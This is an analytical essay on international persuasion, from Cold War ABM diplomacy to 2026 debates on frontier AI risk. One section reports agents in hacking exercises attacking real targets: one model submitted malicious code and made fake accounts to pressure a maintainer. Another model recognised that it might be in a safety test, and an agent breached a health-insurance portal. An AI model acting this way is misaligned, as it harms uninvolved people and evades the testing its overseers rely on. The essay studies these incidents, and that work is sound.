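An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system tries to shoot down incoming missiles. Jack Ruina, who worked on missile defence at the Pentagon until 1963, explained the difficulty in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jack Ruina, 1986*. In the Battle of Britain, the defenders shot down about a tenth of the German bombers in each raid. That was enough, because a bomber that survives only ten raids can't do much damage with ordinary bombs. But if a hundred bombers each carry a one-megaton bomb, which can destroy a city, a defence that stops half of them still lets fifty through. Missiles are even harder to defend against, because the attacker can cheaply add decoys or extra warheads.

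Supporters of an American system answered that saving ten or twenty million lives was worth $20 billion. Ruina thought they were assuming that the Soviet Union would not respond. If it built more missiles, Americans would have paid for a defence and might suffer even greater destruction. The United States responded to Soviet defences in much this way. By the late 1960s it was aiming over 100 Minuteman missiles, more than a tenth of its intercontinental force, at Soviet ABM sites, according to Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017).

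A missile defence can make war more likely even if it stops only a few warheads. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads and could destroy 900 of the other's by attacking first. A defence that stops 80 warheads is almost useless against a full attack, but it would stop most of the 100 that survive a first strike. In a crisis, the country with the defence might be tempted to strike first. Its rival, knowing this, might fire early rather than lose its missiles.

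### From Pugwash to Glassboro

In the early 1960s Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, suggested half in jest that the United States ask the Soviets not to build their defences. Ruina put the case to Soviet scientists in January 1964 at a Pugwash conference in India, where scientists from both blocs met unofficially to discuss nuclear weapons. They thought the interpreter had made a mistake and asked for the argument in writing. Ruina wrote it out that night with help from the physicist Murray Gell-Mann. The Soviet scientists replied that they could see the logic, but that it was strange and made no political sense.

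That same month William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, made a similar proposal to a Soviet official over lunch. In a recollection published by PIR Center (2024), a Russian research institute, the official said the Soviet view at the time was that "Defense is moral and offense is immoral".

A smaller group of American and Soviet scientists then met about once a year. Ruina remembered that around 1966 or 1967 the physicist Lev Artsimovich included ABMs in a talk on dangerous new weapons. At a meeting in Moscow in the winter of 1967, Soviet participants told the Americans several times that their message was getting through.

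The argument against missile defences had reached the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, but had not convinced him. The State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967) contains excerpts that an American official copied from the British record of Kosygin's talks with ministers in London in February 1967. Kosygin said he fully understood that one side's defences encourage the other to build more offensive weapons, and that defences were very costly. But he called the American attitude "obscurantism and misanthropy" because it seemed to favour the cheapest way of killing people. He said that nuclear war would be neutralised if every country perfected its defences, and that if governments limited only defences, they would spend the savings on offensive weapons.

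Four months later President Lyndon Johnson met Kosygin at Glassboro, New Jersey. The two leaders met privately three times, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, but Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, made his case over lunch, in front of both delegations. The official summary, *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*, records that Kosygin said he would agree only if the talks also covered offensive weapons, and that McNamara and Johnson both assured him they would. That afternoon Kosygin was still shocked by a speech in which McNamara had said that offensive weapons were cheaper, and two days later he wanted to discuss Vietnam and the Middle East first. A study of US–Soviet summits in the Reagan Library covers the Glassboro discussions under the heading "Talking Past One Another".

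Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, partly blamed the setting. He thought the large audience had inhibited McNamara, who had been much more convincing when the two of them spoke alone, according to a letter sent from Moscow to the American secretary of state that August (National Security Archive, 1967). This supports Checkel's preference for private talks. But Dobrynin also said that opponents of an agreement, apparently in the Soviet military, could raise technical points that no diplomat could answer. A private talk between McNamara and Kosygin would not have made those opponents any easier to convince.

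### What changed by 1972

The United States and the Soviet Union were about to announce arms talks in August 1968 when Warsaw Pact troops invaded Czechoslovakia. The talks opened in Helsinki in November 1969. The chief negotiators agreed to keep their meetings classified and not to brief the press, according to Tal's *SALT Begins*.

The Soviet position had changed a good deal by then. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) presents American documents from the talks. In the first round, the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, said he was concerned that ABMs were destabilising. In April 1970 the Americans suggested that each side defend only its capital. President Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, may have expected a refusal, but the Soviets soon accepted.

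The United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty in May 1972. It allowed each side one site to defend its capital and another to defend a missile field. It also explicitly banned nationwide defences, at the Soviet Union's suggestion. Five years earlier, Soviet premier Kosygin had said that perfected defences would let mankind live in peace.

The case for persuasion is that Soviet officials had learned American arms control theory. Adler, in *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992), largely credits an epistemic community of American arms control experts, who he says were instrumental in passing their ideas to the Soviet Union. Since two nuclear powers had never fought a war, leaders had to rely on theories about how one might start. The experts also had access to their own government. Wiesner and several other past and present science advisers attended a meeting with the president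 about ABMs (White House, *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967*). Matthew Evangelista, whose work Risse cites, found that contacts between American and Soviet scientists also influenced Soviet arms control decisions in the 1980s.

Sceptics can point instead to cost, technical doubts and the American ABM programme. Cost alone does not explain the timing, because Kosygin was already complaining about the expense when he rejected the American argument in February 1967.

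Technical doubts are harder to dismiss. In August 1970 the CIA reported that the Soviets had greatly reduced their plans for defending Moscow, probably because they recognised that a determined attack could overwhelm the system. But this weakness was also one of Ruina's premises, and American scientists had been explaining it to their Soviet colleagues since 1964. Soviet engineers may have learned it from them or worked it out for themselves.

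The American ABM programme fits the timing of the Soviet change best. At the time of Glassboro the United States had not decided to deploy a system, so it had little to trade. It announced a limited one that September, and in 1969 Nixon replaced it with Safeguard, which he and Kissinger saw as a bargaining chip. Kissinger reported in January 1970 that Safeguard worried the Soviets. By the spring of 1971 Semenov was suggesting an ABM agreement first and a freeze on offensive weapons afterwards. Kosygin had objected to limiting defences alone and demanded broader talks, so Semenov's suggestion went beyond accepting those talks. The Soviets had changed their minds about which weapons to limit first, as we would expect if they wanted to stop Safeguard.

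The Soviets might also have done so because the scientists had convinced them, but nothing they did during the talks clearly shows that they had come to see their own defences as a threat to peace. They kept their system around Moscow, and a government can agree to limit both sides' defences simply because it fears its rival's.

American documents also give a reason to be careful with Semenov's remark. In May 1969 Kissinger told Nixon that an ABM ban was "probably not in our interest", because it would improve the Soviet ability to retaliate. In June 1972 he told members of Congress that limiting defences reduced the incentive to deploy more offensive weapons, as the scientists had been saying. If we had only these two statements, Kissinger would seem to have adopted the scientists' view.

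The papers in between suggest his main problem was a lack of votes. The vice president had to break a tie in the Senate in August 1969 to keep Safeguard funded. In January 1971 Kissinger's own staff estimated that its four planned sites would save only about ten more Minuteman missiles than no defence. That August, Kissinger privately admitted that he had "no military rationale" for the sites. Semenov may have had similar reasons for talking about stability, but we can't learn from American files what his superiors said to each other.

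The two governments didn't need to agree on why the treaty was a good idea. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the treaty's creators and supporters managed to make it serve disarmament, stability and national advantage at once. Shared vocabulary is also weak evidence of agreement. According to *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), both superpowers justified their aims for a later treaty, START I (1991), by appealing to "strategic stability", but they meant different things by it, and the final text reflected the American meaning.

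Most likely, the scientists gave Soviet officials a way of thinking about defence that had seemed strange to them in 1964, and Safeguard gave those officials a reason to act on it. The documents support the second claim better than the first. Moscow's commitment lasted, and Vladimir Putin was still defending the treaty in 2001, shortly before the United States withdrew from it. By then, though, Russia also had an obvious interest in restraining a richer rival's defences.

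### Gorbachev, Germany and the money

Timing is also a problem for Risse's own example, Gorbachev's agreement that a united Germany could join NATO. In February 1990 James Baker appealed to Soviet security, and at the end of May George Bush appealed to Germany's right to choose its allies.

In early May, between the two conversations, the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, asked West Germany for credit. In June, Helmut Kohl's government guaranteed a bank loan of 5 billion marks. In September, it agreed to pay 12 billion marks and lend 3 billion more without interest, largely to cover the cost of temporarily keeping Soviet troops in East Germany, then moving and housing them. Gorbachev therefore gave way to Bush after asking for money but before receiving any.

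Gorbachev conceded the main point months before the two sides had settled most of the price. This is some evidence against the view that Kohl bought his consent, because a hard bargainer would have waited. But Gorbachev's answer to Bush was not final. On 22 June Shevardnadze proposed that the two parts of Germany keep their existing alliance obligations for at least five years after unification. Gorbachev and Kohl settled the question in mid-July, after NATO had offered the Warsaw Pact countries a joint declaration that they were no longer adversaries.

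Gorbachev was also in a weak bargaining position. In March, East Germans had voted for parties that wanted rapid unification, so his remaining leverage was a large army in a country whose elected government wanted to join the West. He could have refused, but he would have lost the credit and much of his new standing abroad, so this is a borderline case of persuasion.

A weak economy doesn't determine a state's policy, though. Risse points out that Gorbachev's predecessors, Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, faced a similarly gloomy economy, yet under them the Soviet Union walked out of arms talks in 1983 and sped up deployment of new nuclear weapons. The comparison shows that the leader mattered, but not that anyone persuaded Gorbachev, who might have come to power with different views. Risse replies that Gorbachev held few firm convictions about foreign policy when he took office in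 1985, and that the origins of some of his later ones can be traced.

### How an idea reaches policy

West German Social Democrats and European peace researchers developed the idea of common security in the 1970s. Egon Bahr, one of the Social Democrats, argued that in the nuclear age a country could be secure only together with its opponent. He brought the idea to an international commission chaired by Olof Palme, the former Swedish prime minister. Its Soviet member, Georgii Arbatov, ran a research institute in Moscow and later advised Gorbachev. In February 1986 Gorbachev said that security between the superpowers could only be mutual, and he later acknowledged that his views were close or identical to those of the commission.

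Gorbachev also acted on these ideas. In December 1988 he announced large troop cuts without asking for anything in return. That is better evidence of conviction than Semenov's remark about stability, because the remark helped the Soviet case against Safeguard, the American missile defense system.

Risse, then publishing as Thomas Risse-Kappen, asked in 1994 why the same idea did much better in some countries than in others. He argued that foreign ideas need a way into a political system and then a domestic coalition strong enough to turn them into policy. The structure of the state affects how hard each step is.

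| Country | Getting a hearing | Winning enough support | What happened to common security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Hard, because only the top leadership counted | Easy once the leader agreed | Influenced policy within four years of the commission's 1982 report |
| West Germany | Harder than in the United States, through parties, churches and unions | Slow, because the system seeks consensus | Became widely accepted after about ten years |
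| United States | Easy, through Congress and competing agencies | Hard, because coalitions keep shifting | Remained a minority view |

Risse says the effect in Moscow depended almost entirely on the leadership's willingness to listen. This seems to imply, though he doesn't say so, that a centralised state might drop an idea as quickly as it adopted it. A new leader would need no one else's permission, and few people outside the government would have a stake in the old policy.

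The ABM Treaty doesn't fit that prediction well, since Moscow supported it under several very different leaders. The American withdrawal does fit Risse's view that foreign ideas rarely have a lasting effect in the United States. Perhaps a centralised state can easily abandon an idea but has no reason to while the idea still serves its interests.

Risse's theory also makes Adler's account of the ABM Treaty harder to accept. Risse writes that exchanges with Western liberals had almost no impact on Soviet foreign policy before Gorbachev, and the Soviet Union signed the treaty under Leonid Brezhnev. Both scholars could be right if the ABM physicists had better access to Soviet leaders than Arbatov's institute did. The leader of the Soviet group, Mikhail Millionshchikov, was vice-president of the Academy of Sciences. But Adler's account would still need evidence that Millionshchikov or his colleagues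 changed minds in the Politburo, and Ruina could report only what they told him.

### Why enemies are hard to convince

Rivals may reject an agreement that they both believe would help them. Each may worry about relative gains, meaning how much it gains compared with the other, because the other could use a larger gain against it later. The political scientist Joseph Grieco expressed this as a formula, in which *k* measures how much a government minds falling behind:

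> value of an agreement = own gain − *k* × (rival's gain − own gain)

Suppose a treaty is worth 6 to one country and 10 to its rival, and the first country subtracts *k* times the gap of 4 from its own gain. If *k* is 0.5, it values the treaty at 4 and signs. If *k* is 2, it values the treaty at −2 and refuses. Convincing its government that the treaty would bring large benefits may not be enough if the rival would benefit more. An accurate study could make agreement less likely by revealing the gap.

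The scientists saw an advantage in an ABM ban because both countries could retaliate after any attack, so neither would want to strike first. In his 1969 memo, Kissinger thought that a stronger Soviet ability to retaliate might weaken an American president's resolve in a crisis. He and the scientists largely agreed about what a ban would do, but he was also thinking about which country would get its way.

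Such a comparison is less troubling when the terms are equal. In March 1971 the Americans proposed four ABM sites for themselves and one for the Soviets, who found the idea absurd. Later offers of three to one and two to one also failed, and the treaty allowed both sides the same number of sites.

Secrecy helps rivals talk frankly, but it also limits what they can say. Negotiators sometimes can't give their best evidence without revealing a weapon. In 1971 Nixon told his delegation to seek limits on future ABM systems, such as laser systems, but not to discuss them in detail, because that would draw attention to American interest in them. The Soviets would not formally name their test site, though both sides knew where it was. Rivals arguing about weapons are therefore likely to leave out facts that a careful listener would want.

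Verification makes up for some of this. The treaty let each side check the other with satellites and similar means, forbade interference with them, and set up a joint commission to handle complaints. A government that can count its rival's launchers doesn't have to decide whether the rival is sincere. But verification can't show that a limit is a good idea.

Solving the verification problem does not always produce an agreement either. In 1986 and 1987, an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up seismic stations near both countries' nuclear test sites. According to Risse, the stations showed publicly that a complete ban on nuclear tests could be verified, which discredited a major American objection to one. The House of Representatives voted for a one-year halt to testing, but the Reagan administration and its allies in Congress, who evidently had other reasons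 for wanting to test, defeated the measure.

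## Is frontier AI risk still new and uncertain to governments?

The seismic stations of the 1980s resolved one objection to a nuclear test ban, but the Reagan administration had decided against a ban for other reasons. Governments seem easier to persuade about frontier AI risk, because the technology changes every few months and most officials have only recently begun to learn about it. If Checkel and Johnston are right that novelty makes people more open to persuasion, governments should be unusually willing to listen.

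However, an official may know little about AI and still have firm views on the issues it affects. For example, she may be convinced that her country must have the best models even if she is unsure how dangerous they are.

Governments have also been thinking about AI for years. According to Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence*, China published a plan in July 2017 to become a global leader in AI by 2030. So the issue is no longer new. It is less clear whether governments know what they want, whether they are still unsure of the facts, and whether their officials are still novices.

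### What experts still disagree about

In May and June, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of predicting events) and members of the public how much harm AI might do (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70 per cent, and the general public 35 per cent.

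Estimates for a global catastrophe, in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, are much lower and depend heavily on how fast AI improves. These are the median expert's:

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

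A minister who asks how large the danger is this century will therefore hear anything from 2 to 10 per cent, because the estimate depends on what happens in the next few years, which nobody knows yet.

Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is riskier because it leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether the harm would ever become catastrophic, and some expected a smaller disaster to make governments impose protections first. That expectation is partly a forecast about persuasion. Someone who thinks governments will learn from a warning can consider catastrophe unlikely even if she thinks the technology is very dangerous.

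Specialists are also unsure whether safeguards would work. In *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues asked American practitioners whether operators could detect and stop an AI agent that had exceeded its limits, then restore safe behaviour. Forty-eight per cent said it depended entirely on implementation, and 26 per cent thought it would be difficult or impossible.

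No model can settle these questions the way the MIT team's model settled those about deep-sea mining fees, because loss of control depends on AI systems that don't exist yet. A government that dislikes a proposal to limit AI can truthfully say that experts disagree, and it can pay for another study.

### What the incidents of 2026 settled

The evidence on some narrower questions has become much firmer. Fox, in *5 Takes on Mythos*, notes that the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment written for governments, discussed AI-assisted hacking largely as a hypothetical risk in 2025, but could describe real cases in its 2026 edition.

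In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous for general release, and gave it to selected organisations so they could secure their software. Sceptics suspected Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and distinguishes finding a flaw in software from writing a program that exploits it. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests that mostly measure exploit writing and estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a likely range of three to thirteen months.

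The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In May, 21 notable organisations recorded more than three and a half times as many serious flaws as in their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for the work, so the organisations may have found more because they searched more. In curl, which is heavily checked software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

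The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of a government department, ran its own tests of the model, so governments did not have to rely on the company's claims. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI calls the model a step up over earlier ones.

In late July AISI found that some AI agents in its hacking exercises had gone after real people and organisations, though it was not testing for this. The agents were supposed to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute's incident report, quoted by Willison (2026), lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 122 attempts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of the 43 runs with its Mythos 5 model. In the most serious case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026),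 the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The attempt failed, and AISI knows of no real harm.

The conditions were unusual because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. The model's written reasoning also described its targets as simulated, so the model might only have misjudged where the exercise ended.

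Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation in a simulation. They restarted the task from a summary of Mythos 5's earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Even with all 16, the model continued the attack in every run they observed, though when asked directly it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models they compared often attacked in situations where the same model, if asked, said the attack would do harm.

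The exception was Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, which never attacked. But its reasoning mentioned more often that it might be in a safety test, and Järviniemi and colleagues think this may explain part of the improvement. They excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, another recent model, from the comparison because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust the results. Testing can show a government that a model misbehaves, but good results are becoming harder to interpret.

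In June an agent belonging to OpenAI, another American company, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, calling the incident "completely unacceptable" while describing its direct implications as minor.

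After these cases, an official can't reasonably deny that AI agents sometimes attack real systems without authorisation, or that the best models can write working attacks. The sources are also hard to dismiss, because although Anthropic might profit from a reputation for powerful models, AISI gained nothing by admitting that its own test had got out of hand. But these cases don't establish that people could permanently lose control of AI. The attacks AISI detected failed, and the worst confirmed damage in Australia was small, by the prime minister's account.

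### New to AI, but not to government

Many officials seem to be novices about the technology. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), American practitioners complain of a "lack of technical expertise among senior officials" and of a policy community badly equipped to tell hype from reality. They say this makes governments dependent on what the industry tells them. Johnston would expect such officials to be easy to convince, but this may also make it easier for companies to sway them.

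American politicians have not yet divided along party lines on the subject either, so a senator can still change her mind about AI without breaking with her party. *What Washington Says About AGI* used one AI model to research every member of Congress and another to score their public statements. Few members had said anything that took artificial general intelligence seriously, and ideology did not explain which ones had, though the author admits the method is noisy. According to the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, officials of both parties publicly opposed a provision limiting AI regulation, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it in 2025. When researchers at the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans whether Kamala Harris would have done better than Donald Trump on a range of policies, "about the same" was a more common answer for AI regulation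 than for any other policy. The researchers think the issue's novelty may be one reason.

The survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues gives the most detailed picture of what security officials believe. Most of the 111 participants had worked in the US government, for a median of ten years. Over 93 per cent had dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy in some form, so they were better informed than most officials. One question was how likely AI was to operate outside human control within ten years.

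The median answer was 33 per cent, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 15 to 75 per cent, so the median is a poor guide to what any particular official thinks. Respondents also distinguished loss of control from disaster. Only 40 per cent of them saw at least a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million or more people by 2050. Most must therefore believe either that people could lose control of AI without mass deaths, or that "loss of control" means something less drastic than it suggests.

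Still, 61 per cent of those who answered both questions put the chance of catastrophe at or above the level they would accept for the sake of American leadership in AI. If that is typical, many security officials don't need to be persuaded that the danger is too high, but they have been unable to turn that view into policy.

The survey sample may not be typical. The researchers sent 350 invitations through their own professional networks, and they warn that people who already saw AI as an important issue may be overrepresented. The Future of Life Institute, which paid for part of the work, published a statement in 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. Everyone surveyed was based in the United States, so the results don't cover officials in Beijing or Brussels.

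The survey records what these officials believed before they heard about the summer's incidents. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Tkeshelashvili pointing out that it opened just after the announcement of Mythos Preview and closed on 15 July, just before the incidents became public.

We can use Bayes' rule to estimate how much they should have changed their minds. Suppose one official starts out thinking there is a 15 per cent chance that people will lose control of AI, and another thinks the chance is 75 per cent, which are the two ends of the middle half of estimates. Suppose also that both think incidents like those of the summer are twice as likely if people are going to lose control as if they aren't.

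> 0.15 / 0.85 × 2 ≈ 0.35, so the first rises to about 26 per cent
>
> 0.75 / 0.25 × 2 = 6, so the second rises to about 86 per cent

Both officials have learned something but are still 60 points apart. The first may change her estimate even less than this. If she thinks any model would misbehave with its safeguards off and access to the internet, she would have expected the July incident either way and has no reason to change it. The follow-up experiments could persuade her more than the incident did, because they address that objection.

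### The race frame

Officials' prior beliefs affect what they do with a fact once they accept it. Many of the officials surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues see AI as dangerous mainly because adversaries could misuse it. Asked for the top three threats that AI poses to American security, 72 per cent included misuse by adversaries, while 39 per cent included people gradually ceding decisions to AI.

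*Red Lines*, a report published in June 2026, takes that view throughout. It describes China's advanced AI systems as "a serious and growing threat to U.S. national security", partly because anyone in the world can download them. A reader could accept all its evidence about what the models can do and conclude that America should build better ones faster.

Chinese officials have their own version of the frame. According to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), an American delegation went to Switzerland in 2024 to discuss the danger of runaway AI. Four people who attended said the Chinese side treated it as an almost theoretical concern and turned the discussion to American export controls, which Beijing saw as an attempt to hold China back. Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, said the Chinese "naturally" see any American proposal to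 limit a capability "as being a trap". If so, the Americans' arguments had the same defect as the campaigner's landmine study.

Economic growth matters as much as rivalry. *MAD problem* reports that Chinese experts tend to see AI as key to the economy, "more nuclear power than nuclear weapon". In Australia, according to Inside Story, some members of the governing party wanted light rules and legal exemptions to attract AI companies, and others wanted strict control. Albanese told a Sydney audience on 15 July that Australia had to set its terms before companies had built whatever they wanted. He did not yet know about the Medicare breach. The news came in September and supported the position he had already taken, so his later plans for a regulator are weak evidence that the breach changed his mind.

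A government can be fully convinced of the danger and keep racing. Suppose it believes that the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if it and its rival both race, 8 per cent if it alone slows down, and 2 per cent if both do. If it slowed down alone, it would lose the lead and reduce the risk by only two percentage points. An agreement could reduce the risk much more, depending on how likely the rival is to keep its word. If the government thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that the rival will, an agreement cuts the risk to 3.5 per cent. If it thinks the chance is 25 per cent, the risk falls only to 6.5 per cent.

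This government's remaining doubts are about its rival, so another study of AI would not help. Policymakers in the United States and China appear to reason this way. *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race* (2026) reports that many of them fear guardrails would let the other side race ahead, even guardrails against something neither side wants, such as AI that helps people make biological weapons.

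More certain facts could even intensify the AI race. An official who worries about attacks on hospitals may take Epoch AI's seven-month figure as a reason to restrict such models, while a colleague who worries about China sees a lead that America should keep. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that treating AI as a national security matter leads governments to accept lower safety standards to adopt it quickly, and that the resulting unreliable systems may leave the United States weaker against China. This is a clever argument to make to a security official because she can accept it without giving up her goal and would only have to change how she pursues it.

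### Is it too late to argue?

The frame seems to have weakened since 2024. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, cites the growing number of incidents with frontier systems as a reason for the two governments to talk. A writer for China-US Focus says that Chinese officials have often seen cooperation with a distrusted rival on sensitive technology as more risky than useful, but that AI's unpredictability is "quietly reshaping this logic". Xue Lan, an adviser to the Chinese government, told an audience at the US Capitol in April that "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe". By September, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), worries about catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' next meeting.

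These views come mostly from academics and advisers who already take part in discussions with Americans. Like the Chinese diplomats Johnston studied, they may not speak for the rest of their government. They also have a reason to tell foreigners that minds are changing. On the American side, respondents were interested enough in AI to spend up to 50 minutes answering the survey.

Both governments adopted the race frame early, and nothing in the evidence suggests that either has given it up. But it leaves many questions open, such as how likely a model is to attack the wrong target or whether a safeguard works, and many officials have neither experience with these questions nor a party line to defend on them. Officials are probably easiest to persuade when the conclusion doesn't require them to trust the rival or fall behind it. Hass and Chan report in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI*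 that before the May summit in Beijing, American Treasury officials proposed to discuss "security and threats from nonstate actors". Neither government has to think better of the other to worry about terrorists and criminals. The Red Cross and the International Labour Organization similarly succeeded by appealing to goals that governments already had.

Loss of control is harder to fit into such a frame, because the systems that might escape control are the ones each government is trying to build first. The simplest way to find out whether the summer's incidents have changed officials' minds about that would be to ask the same 111 people the same questions again. Tkeshelashvili has said she is sure the incidents would have influenced the results, but she can't yet say by how much, or whether the officials who became more worried also became more willing to slow down.

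## Do AI summits, expert panels and US–China talks suit persuasion?

An official who is undecided about AI risk still needs somewhere to hear the arguments and answer them. Since 2023 governments have set up several forums where this could happen, from summits with hundreds of thousands of visitors to talks between a treasury secretary and a vice premier. The forums where people can argue most freely have little power over policy. The US–China dialogue has the most power, but it began as part of trade talks.

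### The summits

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The summit's declaration says that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Three more have followed, and Switzerland is due to host the next summit in 2027.

| Summit | Who signed | What they signed |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States, China and Britain | A declaration that recognises catastrophic risks |
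| Seoul, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration; 27 countries and the EU, but not China, signed a ministers' statement | Promises to cooperate on safety and to work on thresholds for severe risk |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India, but not the United States or Britain | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI |
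| New Delhi, February 2026 | About 90 countries and organisations, including the United States, China and Britain | A broad declaration on sharing AI's benefits, with voluntary measures |

Ministers can't have argued each other into the Bletchley Declaration at the summit, because officials had settled the text beforehand and Britain published it on the first day. The setting was fairly good for argument about other things, with about 150 participants who spent much of the first day in round tables without the press. But the smaller group of governments and companies that met on the second day and backed plans to test new models before release did not include China, the government the others probably most needed to convince.

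Later summits were larger. If 90 delegations each speak for five minutes, seven and a half hours pass before anyone replies. Speakers at such events also address voters and investors at home. In Paris the American vice-president, JD Vance, said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Having said so on camera, he could hardly have voiced doubts later that day.

The list of signatories does not reliably show who was persuaded. The United States signed at Bletchley, refused in Paris and signed again in New Delhi. An election came between the first two decisions, and the New Delhi text was broad enough for a government to sign without changing its mind. Britain also refused to sign in Paris, but because it thought the statement said too little about national security, nearly the opposite of Vance's complaint.

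Summits can also produce promises that others later hold a government to, as the EU's eastern neighbours held it to decades of its own speeches. This has not worked well for AI so far. The ministers in Seoul said they would develop thresholds for severe risks in time for the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contained none, and their governments faced no obvious consequences. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, also promised in Seoul to say which risks they would treat as intolerable.

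### Reports for governments

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific assessment, which became the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. About thirty countries, including China, nominated advisers for the first full edition, but the writers decide what to include. They make no policy recommendations.

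Like the Safety Report, the climate panel describes dangers without telling governments what to do. But governments approve the panel's summaries line by line, which makes the findings awkward to disown later, although the process is slow. No government has to accept the Safety Report's wording, so the report can be frank, but governments can also ignore it. The United States supported the first edition but declined to back the second.

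In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two more bodies. One is a scientific panel of 40 people who serve in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any country. The other is a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with sessions planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The Dialogue does not negotiate a treaty, so delegates have less to defend. But all 193 member states may attend, and much of what their delegates say is public.

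The Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against it and complained that the UN was overreaching, so an American official who cites the panel in Washington is citing a body that her own government opposed. The panel's origin is an advantage in Beijing, which wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. The two groups of experts are also not fully independent of each other, because Bengio belongs to both, so an official should not count agreement between them as two separate findings.

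### Testers and scientists

Government testers have a better setting for argument. In November 2024 nine countries and the EU formed a network of AI safety institutes, whose staff test the same models and compare results. The network has most of the features Johnston recommends: few members, a technical subject, some recognised authorities and nothing to divide. Members may also learn about their own assumptions from joint tests, as the seabed negotiators seem to have done from the model of a deep-sea mine.

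But China is not a member, though Chinese institutions set up their own counterpart in 2025, and the testers don't make policy. Politicians seem to have influenced the testers more than the reverse on whether to use the word "safety". In June 2025 the Trump administration removed it from the name of the American institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the network dropped it from its own name that December.

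Chinese and Western scientists meet without their governments, much as physicists did at Pugwash during the Cold War. The best-known of these meetings, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, took place four times between October 2023 and July 2025. Participants have included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, and Andrew Yao, probably China's most eminent computer scientist. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed several red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

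Participants can think aloud at these meetings because they don't have to defend a national position. But the organisers mostly invite people who already take the danger seriously, so a joint statement is weak evidence that anyone changed their mind. The participants then have to convince officials at home. Some are well placed to do so, including Xue Lan, who advises the Chinese government. But Soviet scientists told Americans that the case against missile defences was gaining acceptance at home while their premier still rejected it.

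### One dialogue with two names

The official talks between Washington and Beijing involve people who can speak to both presidents. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that the two governments agreed to new talks on AI safety after the Beijing summit in May but announced few details. The first session took place in New York in September. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), it was part of the eighth round of the two countries' trade consultations. CCTV News' *中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* names Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as the leaders of the two sides.

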